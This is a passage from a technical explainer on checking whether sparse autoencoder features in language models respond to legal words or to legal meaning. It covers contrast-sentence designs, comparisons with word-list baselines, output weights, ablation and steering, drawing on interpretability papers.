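Adding features to a group never lowers its recall, but it can greatly lower its precision. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that a group can be less precise than any of its members if they fire correctly on the same words but incorrectly on different ones. Suppose ten features all fire on the same 90 legal terms, and each also fires on 10 non-legal words that none of the others fire on. Each feature has a precision of 90%, but together they fire on 90 legal terms and 100 other words, so the group's precision is 47%.

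High recall can be misleading too. A large SAE has so many one-word features that some group of them could cover almost any list of common words, including a random one. Klotz and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score the same procedure gets with an untrained SAE. Bondielli and colleagues looked for the smallest group of features in Llama 3 8B that covered 95% of the words in each part of speech, and the groups remained stable on held-out text. As a control, they gave each word a random part of speech to see how much their classifiers could achieve by memorizing individual words.

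When testing a group of features for legal vocabulary, it would be best to hold out terms as well as text. The researcher would choose the group using half of the terms and test it on the other half. A group made up of one-word features for terms like "plaintiff" and "lessee" will fail, because those features will be inactive on "appellant" and "mortgagee". A group that passes contains at least some features that respond to what legal terms have in common.

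Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, also argue for testing families of features, although they use "absorption" for a different outcome, in which a shared direction for "fruit" replaces separate ones for "apple", "banana" and "pear". In their simplified model, the shared direction is cheaper when

λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

Here λ is the penalty for each active feature, k is the number of family members present at once, and α is the size of each member's difference from the rest. A general legal feature is therefore most likely to replace the specific ones when the model's activations for the terms differ little. The general feature could then have high recall for "legal terms", but the SAE would not represent the differences between them.

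Some legal terms may activate no suitable feature. The Transformer Circuits Thread post found that different kinds of neuroscience text activated different sets of features, but the team could not account for every clear case with a group of interpretable features. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, attribute such gaps partly to training text that rarely mentions specialized subjects. They trained a second, small SAE on what an existing one had failed to reconstruct. With 1,024 extra features, the share of variance explained rose from 57% to 72% on chemistry texts and from 69% to 77% on United Nations debates. They did not test legal texts, but a term like "estoppel" could be missing for the same reason, even if the language model represents it well.

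## Does it respond to the words or to their legal meaning?

In the recall example with eight terms, the feature fired on "party", "notice" and "consideration" only when they had a legal sense. This suggests that it responds to meaning, but legal uses of "party" usually have other legal words around them, and the feature could be responding to those instead. To tell the difference, a researcher has to write contrast sentences that change the meaning while keeping the words the same, and vice versa.

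### Four kinds of sentence

A sentence may or may not contain a legal term, and it may or may not be about something legal, so there are four combinations:

| | About something legal | About something else |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a legal term | Legal use: "The judge denied the motion" | Everyday use: "With her left hand she made a small motion" |
| Contains no legal term | Paraphrase: "The official refused to end the dispute" | Neither: "The host refused to end the dinner" |

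Other everyday uses might mention a tennis court or a birthday party. The six readings of "tracks legal vocabulary" predict different results:

| Reading | Legal use | Everyday use | Paraphrase | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1) One word | Only on that word | Only on that word | Off | Off |
| (2) Legal terms anywhere | Fires | Fires | Off | Off |
| (3) Legal sense of ambiguous words | Fires | Off | Off | Off |
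| (4) Legal subject matter | Fires on nearly every token | Off | Fires on nearly every token | Off |
| (5) Something narrower, such as appeals | Only on appeals | Depends | Depends | Off |
| (6) Legal word likely next | Fires just before the term | Off | Fires where a legal term would fit | Off |

The appeals reading has no fixed prediction in two of the columns because a feature for appeals could respond to the words, their legal sense or the subject. The researcher would have to repeat the test with sentences about appeals and with everyday sentences like "the film has wide appeal".

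The clue to the meaning has to come before the term. In "she made a motion with her hand", the words "with her hand" come too late to affect the activation on "motion". Ending both sentences of a pair on the same word also helps, because the researcher can then compare activations on the same token. A paraphrase and its partner can both end on the same ordinary word. The other tokens still matter for readings 4 and 6, which predict that the feature fires elsewhere in the sentence.

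Let a, b, c and d be the average activations for legal use, everyday use, paraphrase and neither. The standard calculations for a two-by-two experiment are:

effect of the words = [(a − c) + (b − d)] / 2

effect of the meaning = [(a − b) + (c − d)] / 2

interaction = a − b − c + d

Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 wherever it should fire under a given reading, and 0 elsewhere. A feature for legal terms anywhere (reading 2) has a word effect of 1 and a meaning effect of 0. A feature for legal subject matter (reading 4) has a word effect of 0 and a meaning effect of 1. A feature for the legal sense of ambiguous words (reading 3) has a word effect of ½ and a meaning effect of ½, which a mixture of the other two could also produce. The interaction distinguishes reading 3 from such a mixture. It is 1 for reading 3 and 0 for readings 2 and 4, because only reading 3 requires both the word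 and the meaning.

### Testing the invented feature

The ten invented passages examined earlier don't show whether the feature responds to the legal sense of ambiguous words or to documents that people submit to a court. The table shows invented results for four words. The number after each sentence is the activation on its last word.

| Word | Legal use | Everyday use | Paraphrase | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
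| "motion" | The lawyer asked the judge to grant her motion: 9.4 | She raised her hand and made a motion: 3.6 | Hoping to end the dispute early, she sent the official ten pages: 2.0 | Hoping to finish the novel early, she sent the editor ten pages: 0 |
| "complaint" | The builder sued, and the court received his complaint: 9.0 | The soup was cold, and the waiter ignored her complaint: 0.4 | To get back the money they owed him, he handed the official a letter: 3.0 | To thank them for the cake they baked him, he handed the neighbour a letter: 0 |
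| "sentence" | The judge gave the burglar a long sentence: 0 | The teacher gave the class a long sentence: 0 | For robbing the house, he will be locked up for three years: 0 | For painting the house, he will be paid for three years: 0 |
| "party" | The contract requires notice to the other party: 0 | She baked a cake for the birthday party: 0 | Both of them signed the paper, so each must keep the promise: 0 | Both of them love the zoo, so she must keep the promise: 0 |

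The feature is off on "sentence" and "party" even in their legal senses, so reading 3 is too broad. If the activation on "affidavit", the other word suggested earlier, were 8.7, as the court-documents reading predicts, the average activation for legal use over all four words would be 4.6. That average would wrongly suggest a moderate response to every word, so it is best to look at each word before averaging.

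The 3.6 for the everyday use of "motion" may not be a response to the word alone, because people also raise their hands at meetings to propose formal motions, and nothing before "motion" rules out that reading. This makes the sentence a bad test. Suppose the researcher replaces it with "The dancer finished with a slow circular motion", and the activation is 0. The averages for "motion" and "complaint" are then 9.2 for legal use, 0.2 for everyday use, 2.5 for paraphrase and 0 for neither. The word effect is 3.45, the meaning effect is 5.75 and the interaction is 6.5.

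About 70% of the activation in legal use therefore requires both the term and its legal sense. The feature also responds weakly to "pages" and "letter" when someone sends them to an official to settle a dispute. It seems to respond to court documents, and much more strongly when the text uses their legal names.

Two words are too few to establish that a feature prefers legal use. A feature with no such preference would still have a (½)ⁿ chance of firing more strongly on the legal sentence in all n pairs, ignoring ties. That is 25% for two pairs, about 3% for five and 0.1% for ten. Each pair should use a different word to keep the pairs independent.

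### Misleading clues around an ambiguous word

The legal sentences in the table contain "judge", "lawyer" and "sued", and the everyday ones don't. A feature that fires on "motion" whenever "judge" is nearby could get the same results without distinguishing the two senses. The researcher can swap the clues:

- "The judge picked up her racket and walked onto the court."
- "The tennis champion took her sponsor to court."

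A feature for the legal sense should fire on "court" only in the sentence about the sponsor. A feature for legal words near other legal words should fire more strongly in the sentence about the judge. Another useful sentence is "The plaintiff slipped on the wet tennis court", which might appear in a real judgment. The feature should fire on "court" here under reading 4, because the whole sentence is legal subject matter, but not under reading 3.

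Existing collections of ambiguous words can supply many more sentences than one person could write. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) uses the Word-in-Context dataset to evaluate whether SAEs have separate features for separate meanings. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados published the dataset in 2019 to test whether a model's vector for a word changes with its context. The paper's reasoning also offers a less worrying explanation for some polysemantic features. A feature that fires on both tennis courts and courts of law may seem to mix two subjects because it follows one word with two meanings.

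Pairs of sentences that use a word in the same sense serve as a control. If the activation on "court" is 9 in one legal sentence and 4 in another, a gap of 5 between a legal and an everyday sentence is no larger than the feature's normal variation. A researcher who tested only one sentence of each kind would mistake that gap for a difference in meaning.

### Translated terms

Translating a term changes its spelling but keeps most of its meaning. A feature for legal meaning might fire on "demandeur", a French word for "plaintiff", while a feature for English legal words should not.

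In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe a feature that does badly on this test. One task was to detect whether an English sentence contained the phrase "living room", and a single SAE feature for Gemma 2 9B did this almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC, the ranking score in the trade-secret study, is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one.) When they translated the test sentences into French, the feature's AUC fell to 0.64. They then had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages. The feature was more active on the English version than on any other, and it did not fire on the French one. Its automated label was "mentions of living rooms", but "the English phrase 'living room'" would have been more accurate.

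If a legal-looking feature also fires on French, German and Spanish legal terms, it is probably not responding to spelling. If it doesn't fire on them, the result is harder to interpret. The feature could still distinguish the legal sense of "court" from the everyday one in English, or the model might not represent the foreign terms well. Legal systems also differ, so some terms have no exact equivalent, such as the English "tort", a civil wrong for which someone can sue.

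One test uses French words that are spelled like English legal terms. "Il a tort" means "he is wrong", and "il est trop court" means "it is too short". Neither sentence has anything to do with law, so a feature that fires on "tort" and "court" in them is responding to the spelling.

### How supposed reasoning features failed

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran a large test of whether features respond to words or to their meaning. Earlier researchers had looked for reasoning features by selecting those that fire more on step-by-step solutions than on other text. But step-by-step solutions also contain many words like "wait", "but" and "let", so a feature that responds to one of these words could be mistaken for a reasoning feature.

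Ma and colleagues set three conditions for a genuine reasoning feature. It should fire much more on reasoning than on other text, stay off when other text merely contains phrases common in reasoning, and keep firing when someone rewords the reasoning. The equivalent conditions for a legal feature would be that it fires on legal uses of a word, stays off on everyday uses, and keeps firing when someone paraphrases the legal text.

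They tested 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. From each collection of text they sampled 1,000 passages, cut them to 64 tokens and recorded each feature's strongest activation in each passage. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d:

d = (average on reasoning − average on other text) / pooled standard deviation

The candidates were the 100 features with the highest Cohen's d in each combination. For each candidate, the team found the tokens that activated it most strongly and inserted a few of them into text that contained no reasoning. They tried single tokens at the start of the text, spread through it or in place of existing words. They also tried sequences of two or three tokens, and tokens together with the words that usually precede them. The team then used Cohen's d to measure how much the insertion raised the feature's activation.

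Between 45% and 90% of the candidates in each combination responded at least weakly. The table adds up the results for 14 of the 22 combinations, which cover two Gemma 3 models and a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. It counts a feature separately for each dataset.

| Effect of inserting the tokens | Cohen's d | Candidates | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 614 | 44% |
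| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 167 | 12% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 255 | 18% |
| Negligible | Below 0.2, or not statistically significant | 364 | 26% |

The 90% figure includes small effects, and the team classified each feature by its strongest response to any kind of insertion, which favours the explanation that features respond to words. Even so, inserting a few tokens had a large effect on nearly half of the candidates.

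The team then took up to 20 of the remaining features from each of these combinations, 248 in all, and had Gemini 3 Pro try to find counterexamples. They gave the model each feature's top tokens and some passages that activated it, and the model proposed a pattern that the feature might be detecting. It then wrote text that had the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrased the original reasoning to remove the pattern. Text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature at more than half of the feature's maximum on the original passages. A paraphrase counted if the activation was below 5% of that maximum. The model had up to ten rounds to find three of each.

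None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and the procedure classified 236 of them with high confidence as something else. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down", and others to the formal style of "We are given". If the 248 were a random sample of such features, we could be 95% confident that at most 1.2% of all such features are genuine.

This test is demanding because a model gets repeated attempts to break each feature, so a useful but imperfect feature could easily fail. Ma and colleagues call their definition intentionally strict, and they limit their conclusion to single features chosen by comparing activations. The model being studied might instead represent reasoning with combinations of many features, or with features that mix reasoning and wording.

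The same result would be weaker evidence against a legal interpretation. A feature that fires when someone inserts "wait" into a recipe is not a feature for reasoning, but one that fires on an inserted "plaintiff" could well be a feature for legal terms (reading 2). The result would count only against the claim that the feature needs legal subject matter (reading 4). Inserting tokens is also a poor test for ambiguous words. "Court" has no clear meaning when inserted at random into a recipe, and the model may represent it in its legal sense by default, so a sentence about tennis is a better test.

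### Why sparsity can favour words

Ma and colleagues offer a simplified account of why an SAE might preserve a recurring word better than the content that comes with it. They write the activity vector as

h = a v₁ + b g

where v₁ is the direction of a cue that is the same every time, such as "wait". The vector g represents content that varies from one passage to the next, spread randomly over many other directions. They assume that the SAE already has a feature for every direction. With an L1 penalty of λ, the best code reduces the size of each component by λ/2, and sets to zero any component that is smaller than that.

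In an invented example, a and b are both 1, the content has 100 directions and λ is 0.4. The reduction is 0.2, so the cue's strength falls from 1 to 0.8. The content is as large as the cue in total, but its typical size in each direction is only 1/√100, or 0.1. About 95% of its components are below 0.2 and disappear. The code keeps 64% of the cue's squared length and only about 1% of the content's.

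Something similar could happen with legal text. "Plaintiff" is the same word in every lawsuit, but there are many ways to describe one person seeking compensation from another, which would make the word easier for an SAE to represent than the situation. The calculation doesn't show that trained SAEs do this, because it leaves out how they learn their directions. Legal content that recurs often enough could also get its own feature. Ma and colleagues present the calculation as a reason for their experiments.

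### Legal facts or familiar phrases?

Zhang and Ashley's trade-secret study, described at the start, comes closest to testing for legal content. Single features ranked the passages well, and five well-chosen features from a middle layer did even better, with an average AUC of about 0.99. But a simple word-based classifier was also nearly perfect.

The way Zhang and Ashley made their passages helps explain this. Tencent's Hy3 was the main model that wrote them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash labeled each one against all 26 definitions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 settled disagreements. The result was 6,992 passages with a fact pattern and 901 without. In a blind check of 220 passages, human and model labels agreed on 217, so the labels are reliable. But Zhang and Ashley print four examples of the pattern in which a plaintiff adopted no security measures, and three of them give the answer away with the same phrase,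 "on a shared drive with no access controls", though the industry and the kind of information differ. A feature for that phrase would activate on all three without representing anything about trade-secret law.

Another of their results suggests that some features follow a topic more closely than a legal distinction. These disputes depend partly on whether a competitor could have learned the secret by reverse engineering the product, and whether the defendant did. In Qwen3-1.7B, the same feature was the best single predictor of both. Zhang and Ashley interpret this as one feature responding to two questions about the same activity.

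A high AUC doesn't rule this out. Suppose that a feature recognizes reverse engineering perfectly but can't tell "could have" from "did". When the task is to find passages in which the defendant did it, only about 135 of the roughly 3,800 negative test passages would be about the mere possibility. The feature would be at chance on that 3.5% and perfect on the rest, so its AUC would be

1 − (0.5 × 0.035) ≈ 0.98

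even though it had missed the legal difference completely. Testing it only on pairs of "could have" and "did" passages would bring the score down to 0.5.

Zhang and Ashley propose contrast passages that change the legal facts but keep the wording the same. In one example, someone other than the plaintiff takes the security measures. In another, the access restrictions have no legal significance. They also recommend matching the lengths of the passages, varying the wording more and testing the features on full judicial opinions.

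The invented sentences below apply the first two ideas to the pattern in which the plaintiff did take security measures:

| Sentence | Does the pattern apply? |
|---|---|
| The plaintiff kept the formula in a locked cabinet. | Yes |
| The plaintiff's rival kept its own formula in a locked cabinet. | No |
| The plaintiff kept the biscuits in a locked cabinet. | No |
| Only two of the plaintiff's staff were ever allowed to see the recipe. | Yes |

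The first three sentences share nearly all their words, and the fourth describes a security measure that involves no lock or cabinet. A feature for the legal pattern should fire on the first and fourth, while a feature for locked cabinets should fire on the first three.

### A legal concept in AxBench

Stanford NLP's *AxBench* (2024) is a benchmark for methods that detect concepts in a language model's activity or use them to change its output. Stanford NLP also has a page of examples for the concept "topics related to legal or regulatory matters". This page probably doesn't show an SAE feature, although it looks much like an SAE dashboard, with top activations followed by examples from seven intervals. The page doesn't identify its method, but the *AxBench* documentation lists the tool that displays these pages among the resources for its supervised dictionaries, alongside demonstrations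 of a method called ReFT-r1. These dictionaries learn a direction for each concept from examples written for that concept, whereas an SAE learns its features without labels.

If someone trained a detector to find legal and regulatory topics, we should expect its top examples to be about those topics. AxBench can take its concepts from published SAE labels, so the phrase may have begun as the label of an SAE feature. Even then, the examples on the page would show how well the new detector fits the phrase, not whether the original feature did.

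The examples still illustrate the two-by-two test. The strongest ones compare subatomic particles with regulatory frameworks, discuss rules for clearing ice from walkways, and liken chefs to firms that adapt to new regulations. The subjects vary widely, but every passage contains a word such as "legal", "regulatory", "regulations" or "legislation". Because none of them is a paraphrase, they can't show whether the detector responds to legal topics or to those words.

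Some passages further down contain legal words but are about something else, and these look like deliberate counterexamples. In the fourth interval, an answer about California begins "there are contract 13 professional basketball teams" and later includes the phrase "talent and competition contract and expand". In the fifth, Mats Sundin is described as "a law captain" of the Toronto Maple Leafs.

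The intervals seem to run from strong to weak activation, since legal text fills the first three. If so, the low position of the sports passages containing "contract" and "law" suggests that these words don't activate the detector strongly on their own. But there are only two such passages, their activation values aren't given, and the same intervals include passages with no legal words, such as a Python program that prints the date.

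The test sentences could also be better. "Contract 13 professional basketball teams" has no clear meaning, so it tests an inserted token rather than everyday use of the word. In "talent and competition contract and expand", the verb means "shrink", but the word that makes this clear, "expand", comes after it. The legal meaning is also plausible in that context because professional basketball players sign contracts. "The metal began to cool and contract" would be a cleaner test.

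### Comparing the feature with a word list

AxBench and the trade-secret study both show why a feature's score needs to be compared with a simple baseline. Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard* gives average AUCs for 500 concepts at two layers in each of two model sizes. The table shows five of the leaderboard's methods.

| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Difference between average activity with and without the concept | 0.942 |
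| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| SAE feature chosen by its performance on labeled examples | 0.917 |
| Bag of words, which uses only the words in the text | 0.914 |
| SAE feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 |

Choosing features by performance instead of label closes most of the gap. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, likewise report that supervised selection and labeling make SAE features much better at steering a model. So much of the poor result comes from the original labels or the way people choose features. But even the well-chosen features barely beat counting words, so their scores are little evidence that they respond to anything beyond wording.

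In a broader test on 113 classification tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers trained on selected SAE features with five standard methods that used the model's activity vectors directly. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and then measured its performance on new examples. When they added SAE classifiers to the options, an SAE classifier was chosen on 14 tasks, but average performance on new examples fell slightly. SAEs gave no consistent advantage when training data was scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong.

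A feature may still be useful for understanding a model, which is a different goal from classifying text. More relevant here, the study shows how easily a feature can do well for the wrong reason. One feature distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82, although it fired mainly on punctuation. In the dataset, the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop, and the human ones with a space. Similarly, a feature could separate court opinions from news by responding to the section sign or to the "v." in case names.

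Contrast sentences make the comparison with a word list much more informative. If both sentences of a pair end in "court", a list that scores only that word gives them the same score, so its AUC is exactly 0.5 and any improvement from the feature must come from the context. The researcher can also train a linear probe on the activity vectors for some ambiguous words and test it on others. If the probe can separate legal from everyday uses and the feature can't, the layer contains the distinction but this feature doesn't track it. If neither can, the sentences may be unclear, or the model's vectors for the two senses may not diverge until a later layer, in which case the same sentences are worth trying on an SAE from a later layer.

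## What does the feature do to the model's output?

Contrast sentences show what makes a feature fire, but not whether its firing changes what the model writes next. An SAE learns only from the model's activity, so, as Bricken and colleagues note, a feature could in theory reflect a pattern in the text that the model doesn't use in its predictions. A researcher can check this by calculating the feature's output weights, removing the feature while the model runs (ablation), or turning it up (steering). The researcher also needs the output weights to test the sixth reading, that a legal word is likely to come next.

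### How output weights work

In its last step, a language model multiplies its final vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one column of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, or logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability of coming next. To get a feature's output weights, we multiply its direction d by the same matrix:

output weight of token t = d · u_t

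Here u_t is the column for token t. An activation of f then adds about f times the output weight to that token's logit.

The invented feature that fired at 1.1 on "plaintiff" had the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). If the column for "filed" is (1.0, 0.3, 0.5), the output weight is 0.6 + 0 + 0.4 = 1.0, and the feature adds 1.1 to the logit of "filed". This multiplies the odds of "filed" by e^1.1, or about 3, if the other logits stay the same. A probability of 1% would rise to 2.9%, but one in a million would rise only to three in a million, too small a change to notice in the model's writing.

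Bricken and colleagues give three reasons output weights might overstate a feature's effect. The weights may be too small to matter once multiplied by real activations. Other features may make the same tokens very unlikely whenever this one fires. The model also rescales its vector just before the unembedding, by an amount that depends on the whole vector, so any calculation for a single direction is approximate. In a model with more layers than theirs, the calculation also leaves out what later layers do with the feature.

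### Eight features with legal labels

The Neuronpedia labels for all eight features in the table mention legal terms, concepts or proceedings. The rows run from the earliest position in a model to the latest, and layer numbers start at 0. The number in brackets is the largest output weight in each direction.

| Model | Layer | Density | Raised most | Lowered most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5 of 26 | 0.010% | "Cursors" (0.63), an apostrophe, "Prof" | "enfans" (−0.80), "ivelany" |
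| Gemma 2 9B-IT | 9 of 42 | 0.030% | "legal" (1.47), "légal", "legales", "legally" | "szczegól" (−0.44), "ContentAsync" |
| Pythia-70M | 1 of 6 | 0.133% | "INGS" (1.73), "aries", "course" | Part of a special character (−1.73), "dex" |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12 of 26 | 0.487% | "MainAxisSize" (0.69), "counsel", "attorney" | "AutoScaleMode" (−0.56), "entsch" |
| GPT-2 Small | 7 of 12 | 0.499% | "plagiar" (1.11), "DMCA", "antitrust", "lawsuits" | "apest" (−0.92), "chens" |
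| Llama 3.1 8B | 24 of 32 | 0.174% | "appeal" (0.36), "review", "cert", "reversal" | "plaintiff" (−0.21), "courtroom" |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36 of 42 | 1.667% | "filed" (1.39), "filing", "suing", "petition" | "SequentialGroup" (−0.50), "awtextra" |
| Gemma 2 9B | 41 of 42 | 1.314% | "trusts" (0.56), "landlord", "appeals", "workers" | "legally" (−0.67), "lawyers", "legal" |

Many of these tokens are fragments of words or names from computer code and are probably noise. For Bricken and colleagues' Arabic-script feature, most tokens had output weights around zero, while a small group of Arabic characters and pieces of them had much higher weights. A matching feature from a second model also had this small group, but the weights around zero were mostly unrelated between the two models. The team suspects that those weights come from interference between overlapping directions.

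Comparing the largest positive and negative weights therefore helps show whether the top tokens stand out from the noise. For the Gemma feature that raises "legal", the largest positive weight is more than three times as large in magnitude as the largest negative one. For the Pythia feature, the two are the same size, as we would expect if both were noise. The fragment "hoeddwyd" is also among the ten tokens lowered most by both the "legal" feature and the "filed" feature, although the two features raise quite different words.

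The "legal" feature looks like reading 1, a feature for one word. The ten tokens it raises most are all forms of "legal", including French, Spanish and Italian ones, rather than other legal terms like "court" or "statute". Neuronpedia labels it both "references to legal terms and concepts" and "legal and legally", and the output weights fit the second label much better.

The feature that raises "filed" and "suing" fits a narrow form of reading 6, because it makes words for starting a lawsuit more likely. But according to Neuronpedia, it fires on about one token in 60, which is far more often than text mentions filing a lawsuit, even in a corpus with many court opinions. It may fire throughout legal documents (reading 4) and have a visible effect only where one of these words would fit.

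Llama's feature combines reading 6 with the appeals version of reading 5. "Cert" is short for certiorari, an order by which a higher court agrees to review a case. Neuronpedia also lists "rehe", the start of "rehearing". The feature lowers "plaintiff" and "courtroom", which makes sense because appeals courts often call the parties "appellant" and "appellee" and don't usually hear witnesses. If we saw only that it lowers "plaintiff", we might wrongly conclude that it has nothing to do with law.

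GPT-2's feature mostly raises the logits of words for things people sue or accuse each other over. Neuronpedia's list includes "copyright", "defamation" and "bankruptcy", but no words for judges or courts. This is another narrow version of reading 6, although "blacklist" and "Spoiler" are also in the top ten and the negative weights are nearly as large as the positive ones.

The last feature in the table lowers "legal" and "lawyer", which seems to contradict its label, but the words Neuronpedia lists as raised, such as "elder", "consumer", "labor" and "landlord", often describe areas of law. The feature may fire just after the text mentions a lawyer, when the text is unlikely to repeat the word and likely to name a speciality, as in "a lawyer who advises on trusts". This explanation would rule out the simplest version of reading 6 but leave every reading about the feature's inputs open.

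The other three features are less informative. The middle-layer Gemma feature raises "counsel" and "attorney", which suggests it is specific to lawyers, but two programming names rank above them on Neuronpedia. Neuronpedia's list for the early Gemma feature and the list for the Pythia feature contain nothing recognizably legal and don't support any of the six readings over the others.

None of the eight features raises a broad range of legal terms, but another feature on Neuronpedia does. It is labeled "legal terms and court-related phrases" and raises "unconstitutional", "jury", "plaintiff", "appellate" and "statute".

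### Why a mismatch doesn't refute the label

A feature fires on the current token, but its output weights affect the model's prediction of the next one. After "plaintiff", the next word is often "filed", "alleges" or "was", so a perfect detector of legal terms (reading 2) might mostly raise the probability of ordinary words. Readings 1 to 5 are claims about when the feature fires, and we can't use output weights to refute them without also assuming something about how the model uses the feature.

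This is especially true in early layers, because many later layers can still transform what the feature adds. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured how the role of features changes with depth. They took 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and gave each feature two scores. The input score is the share of its top activating tokens that are also among the 20 tokens with the highest output weights. For the output score, they turned the feature up strongly on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and calculated

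P = (1 − r/V) × p

before and after. Here p is the probability of the best-ranked of those 20 tokens, r is its rank and V is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the increase in P.

In the first half of the model, features tended to have high input scores and near-zero output scores. In the last third, the reverse was true, and in between, both scores were low. One layer-8 feature, with an input score of 0.82, fires on "primary" and has output weights for the same word. Turning it up moderately produced a sentence about a teacher, and turning it up further produced the word "school" repeatedly, as if the model were continuing from "primary". A layer-22 feature with output weights for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Turning it up produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

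*From Input to Output* (2026) likewise reports that a feature's output weights often repeat its activating tokens in shallow layers and more closely match the effect of steering in deep layers. In the middle layers, neither the output weights nor the activating text reliably describes that effect. So the layer-9 "legal" feature may raise "legal" only because it detects "legal". The features in layers 24, 36 and 41 are much better evidence of what the model writes next.

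### The weight-based account

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, try to describe features from the model's weights alone, without a corpus or a language model to write labels. They treat each feature as something that reads and writes. They use output weights to find what it writes, and they multiply its encoder weights by the model's embedding matrix (the starting vectors for each token) to find what it reads.

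They count a feature as "semantic" if it passes three tests on its highest-scoring tokens. The top ten must have similar spellings and vectors, and the scores of the top 100 must be concentrated on a few tokens. They set each cut-off at the median for a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. On the output side, an average of 24% of features per layer passed in Gemma 2 2B, 26% in Gemma 2 9B and 21% in Llama 3.1 8B.

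The spelling test counts the single-character changes needed to turn one token into another. "Legal" and "legally" differ by two characters out of seven, a similarity of 0.71, while "DMCA" and "antitrust" have a similarity of zero. A feature that raises many forms of one word will therefore pass much more easily than one that raises many different legal terms. A feature that fails the test may still have a meaning.

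The results also explain why early features can look different across models. In Llama, almost no features in early layers passed on the output side, but more than half in the last layer did. On the input side, the pass rate started very high and was negligible after the first third of the model. In Gemma, pass rates on both sides were high in early and late layers and lower in between. Gemma uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so an early feature that responds to "legal" can also appear to promote it in the output. For an early Llama feature with a legal label, the encoder weights are more useful to examine.

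Liu and Deng then tested whether the output weights predict real effects. They took up to 100 semantic features from each of 16 layers. For each feature, they ran the prompt that activated it most strongly, up to the token where it fired. They then removed the feature and measured the change in the logit of the token it raises most. For comparison, they removed a non-semantic feature that fired at the same place and had a direction vector of nearly the same length. The table gives some of the results.

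| Model | Layer | Median change, semantic feature | Median change, comparison feature | Pairs in which the semantic feature had more effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 | 1.36 | 0.04 | 92% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 97% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 40 | 7.13 | 0.03 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 1.21 | 0.11 | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24 | 3.74 | 0.10 | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30 | 4.64 | 0.09 | 88% |

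A change of 3.74 in a logit multiplies or divides the odds by about 42, so these features clearly matter to the prediction. But the comparison between them is uneven, because the prompt was the one on which the semantic feature fired most strongly, while the other feature only had to fire. A feature's contribution is its activation times the length of its direction, and the experiment matched only the lengths. It also provides no evidence about weak firings.

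Liu and Deng found many other features that influence the model's attention heads. Some affect which earlier tokens a token attends to, and others affect how much attention a token gets from later ones. Removing a feature of the first kind changed the relevant attention by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a comparison feature, depending on the layer. For the second kind, the median was 9 to 37 times as much. A legal feature could work this way by marking "plaintiff" so that a later "she" attends to it. Its output weights might look like noise even though the model relied on it.

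### Removing the feature

Ablation tests what the feature contributes to a particular prediction. Bricken and colleagues' ablation of an Arabic-script feature, which was very precise at strong activations, is a good example to follow for a legal feature. They ran a passage through the network up to the layer the SAE was trained on, subtracted the feature's contribution at every token, and ran the rest of the network. Subtracting only that contribution is important because replacing the whole activation vector with the SAE's reconstruction would mix the effect of removing the feature with the effect of the SAE's errors.

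In the paper's example, removing the feature made every Arabic-script token in the passage less likely. The only tokens that became more likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts, such as the full stop. Removing the feature had the same kind of effect, but smaller, in passages where it fired about half as strongly. All of these results matched the output weights.

The equivalent test for a legal feature would be to remove it while the model reads contracts, judgments and news stories, and record which next tokens become less likely. Removing any feature can make a model slightly worse, so the researcher needs a control. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) uses a ratio called ablation specificity, which is the drop in the target divided by the average change in everything else. If removing the feature lowered the log-probability of legal next words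 by 0.60 and changed that of other words by an average of 0.05, the ratio would be 12. A ratio close to 1 would mean that removing the feature had done only general damage.

A small effect is harder to interpret, because other features may serve the same function. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found three features in Qwen3-1.7B that all influenced how the model answered introspective questions. The model's recipes and car-repair instructions stayed intact when any one feature was suppressed, but suppressing all three together produced sentences with placeholders instead of content. An SAE may likewise spread legal vocabulary over several features, so seeing no change after removing one wouldn't show that the model doesn't use that feature.

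The feature's effect may also vary between passages. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) compared how removing a feature changed the logits across many contexts. They conclude that a feature can be interpretable and affect the output without pushing it in a consistent direction. An average over many legal passages could hide this variation, so individual cases are worth checking too.

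### Turning the feature up

In steering, the researcher instead adds extra activation to the feature, often on text where it would normally be off, and reads what the model writes. Bricken and colleagues gave their model the numbers from 1 to 10, separated by commas, and held the Arabic-script feature at the highest activation they had observed. Instead of continuing the list, the model produced Arabic script.

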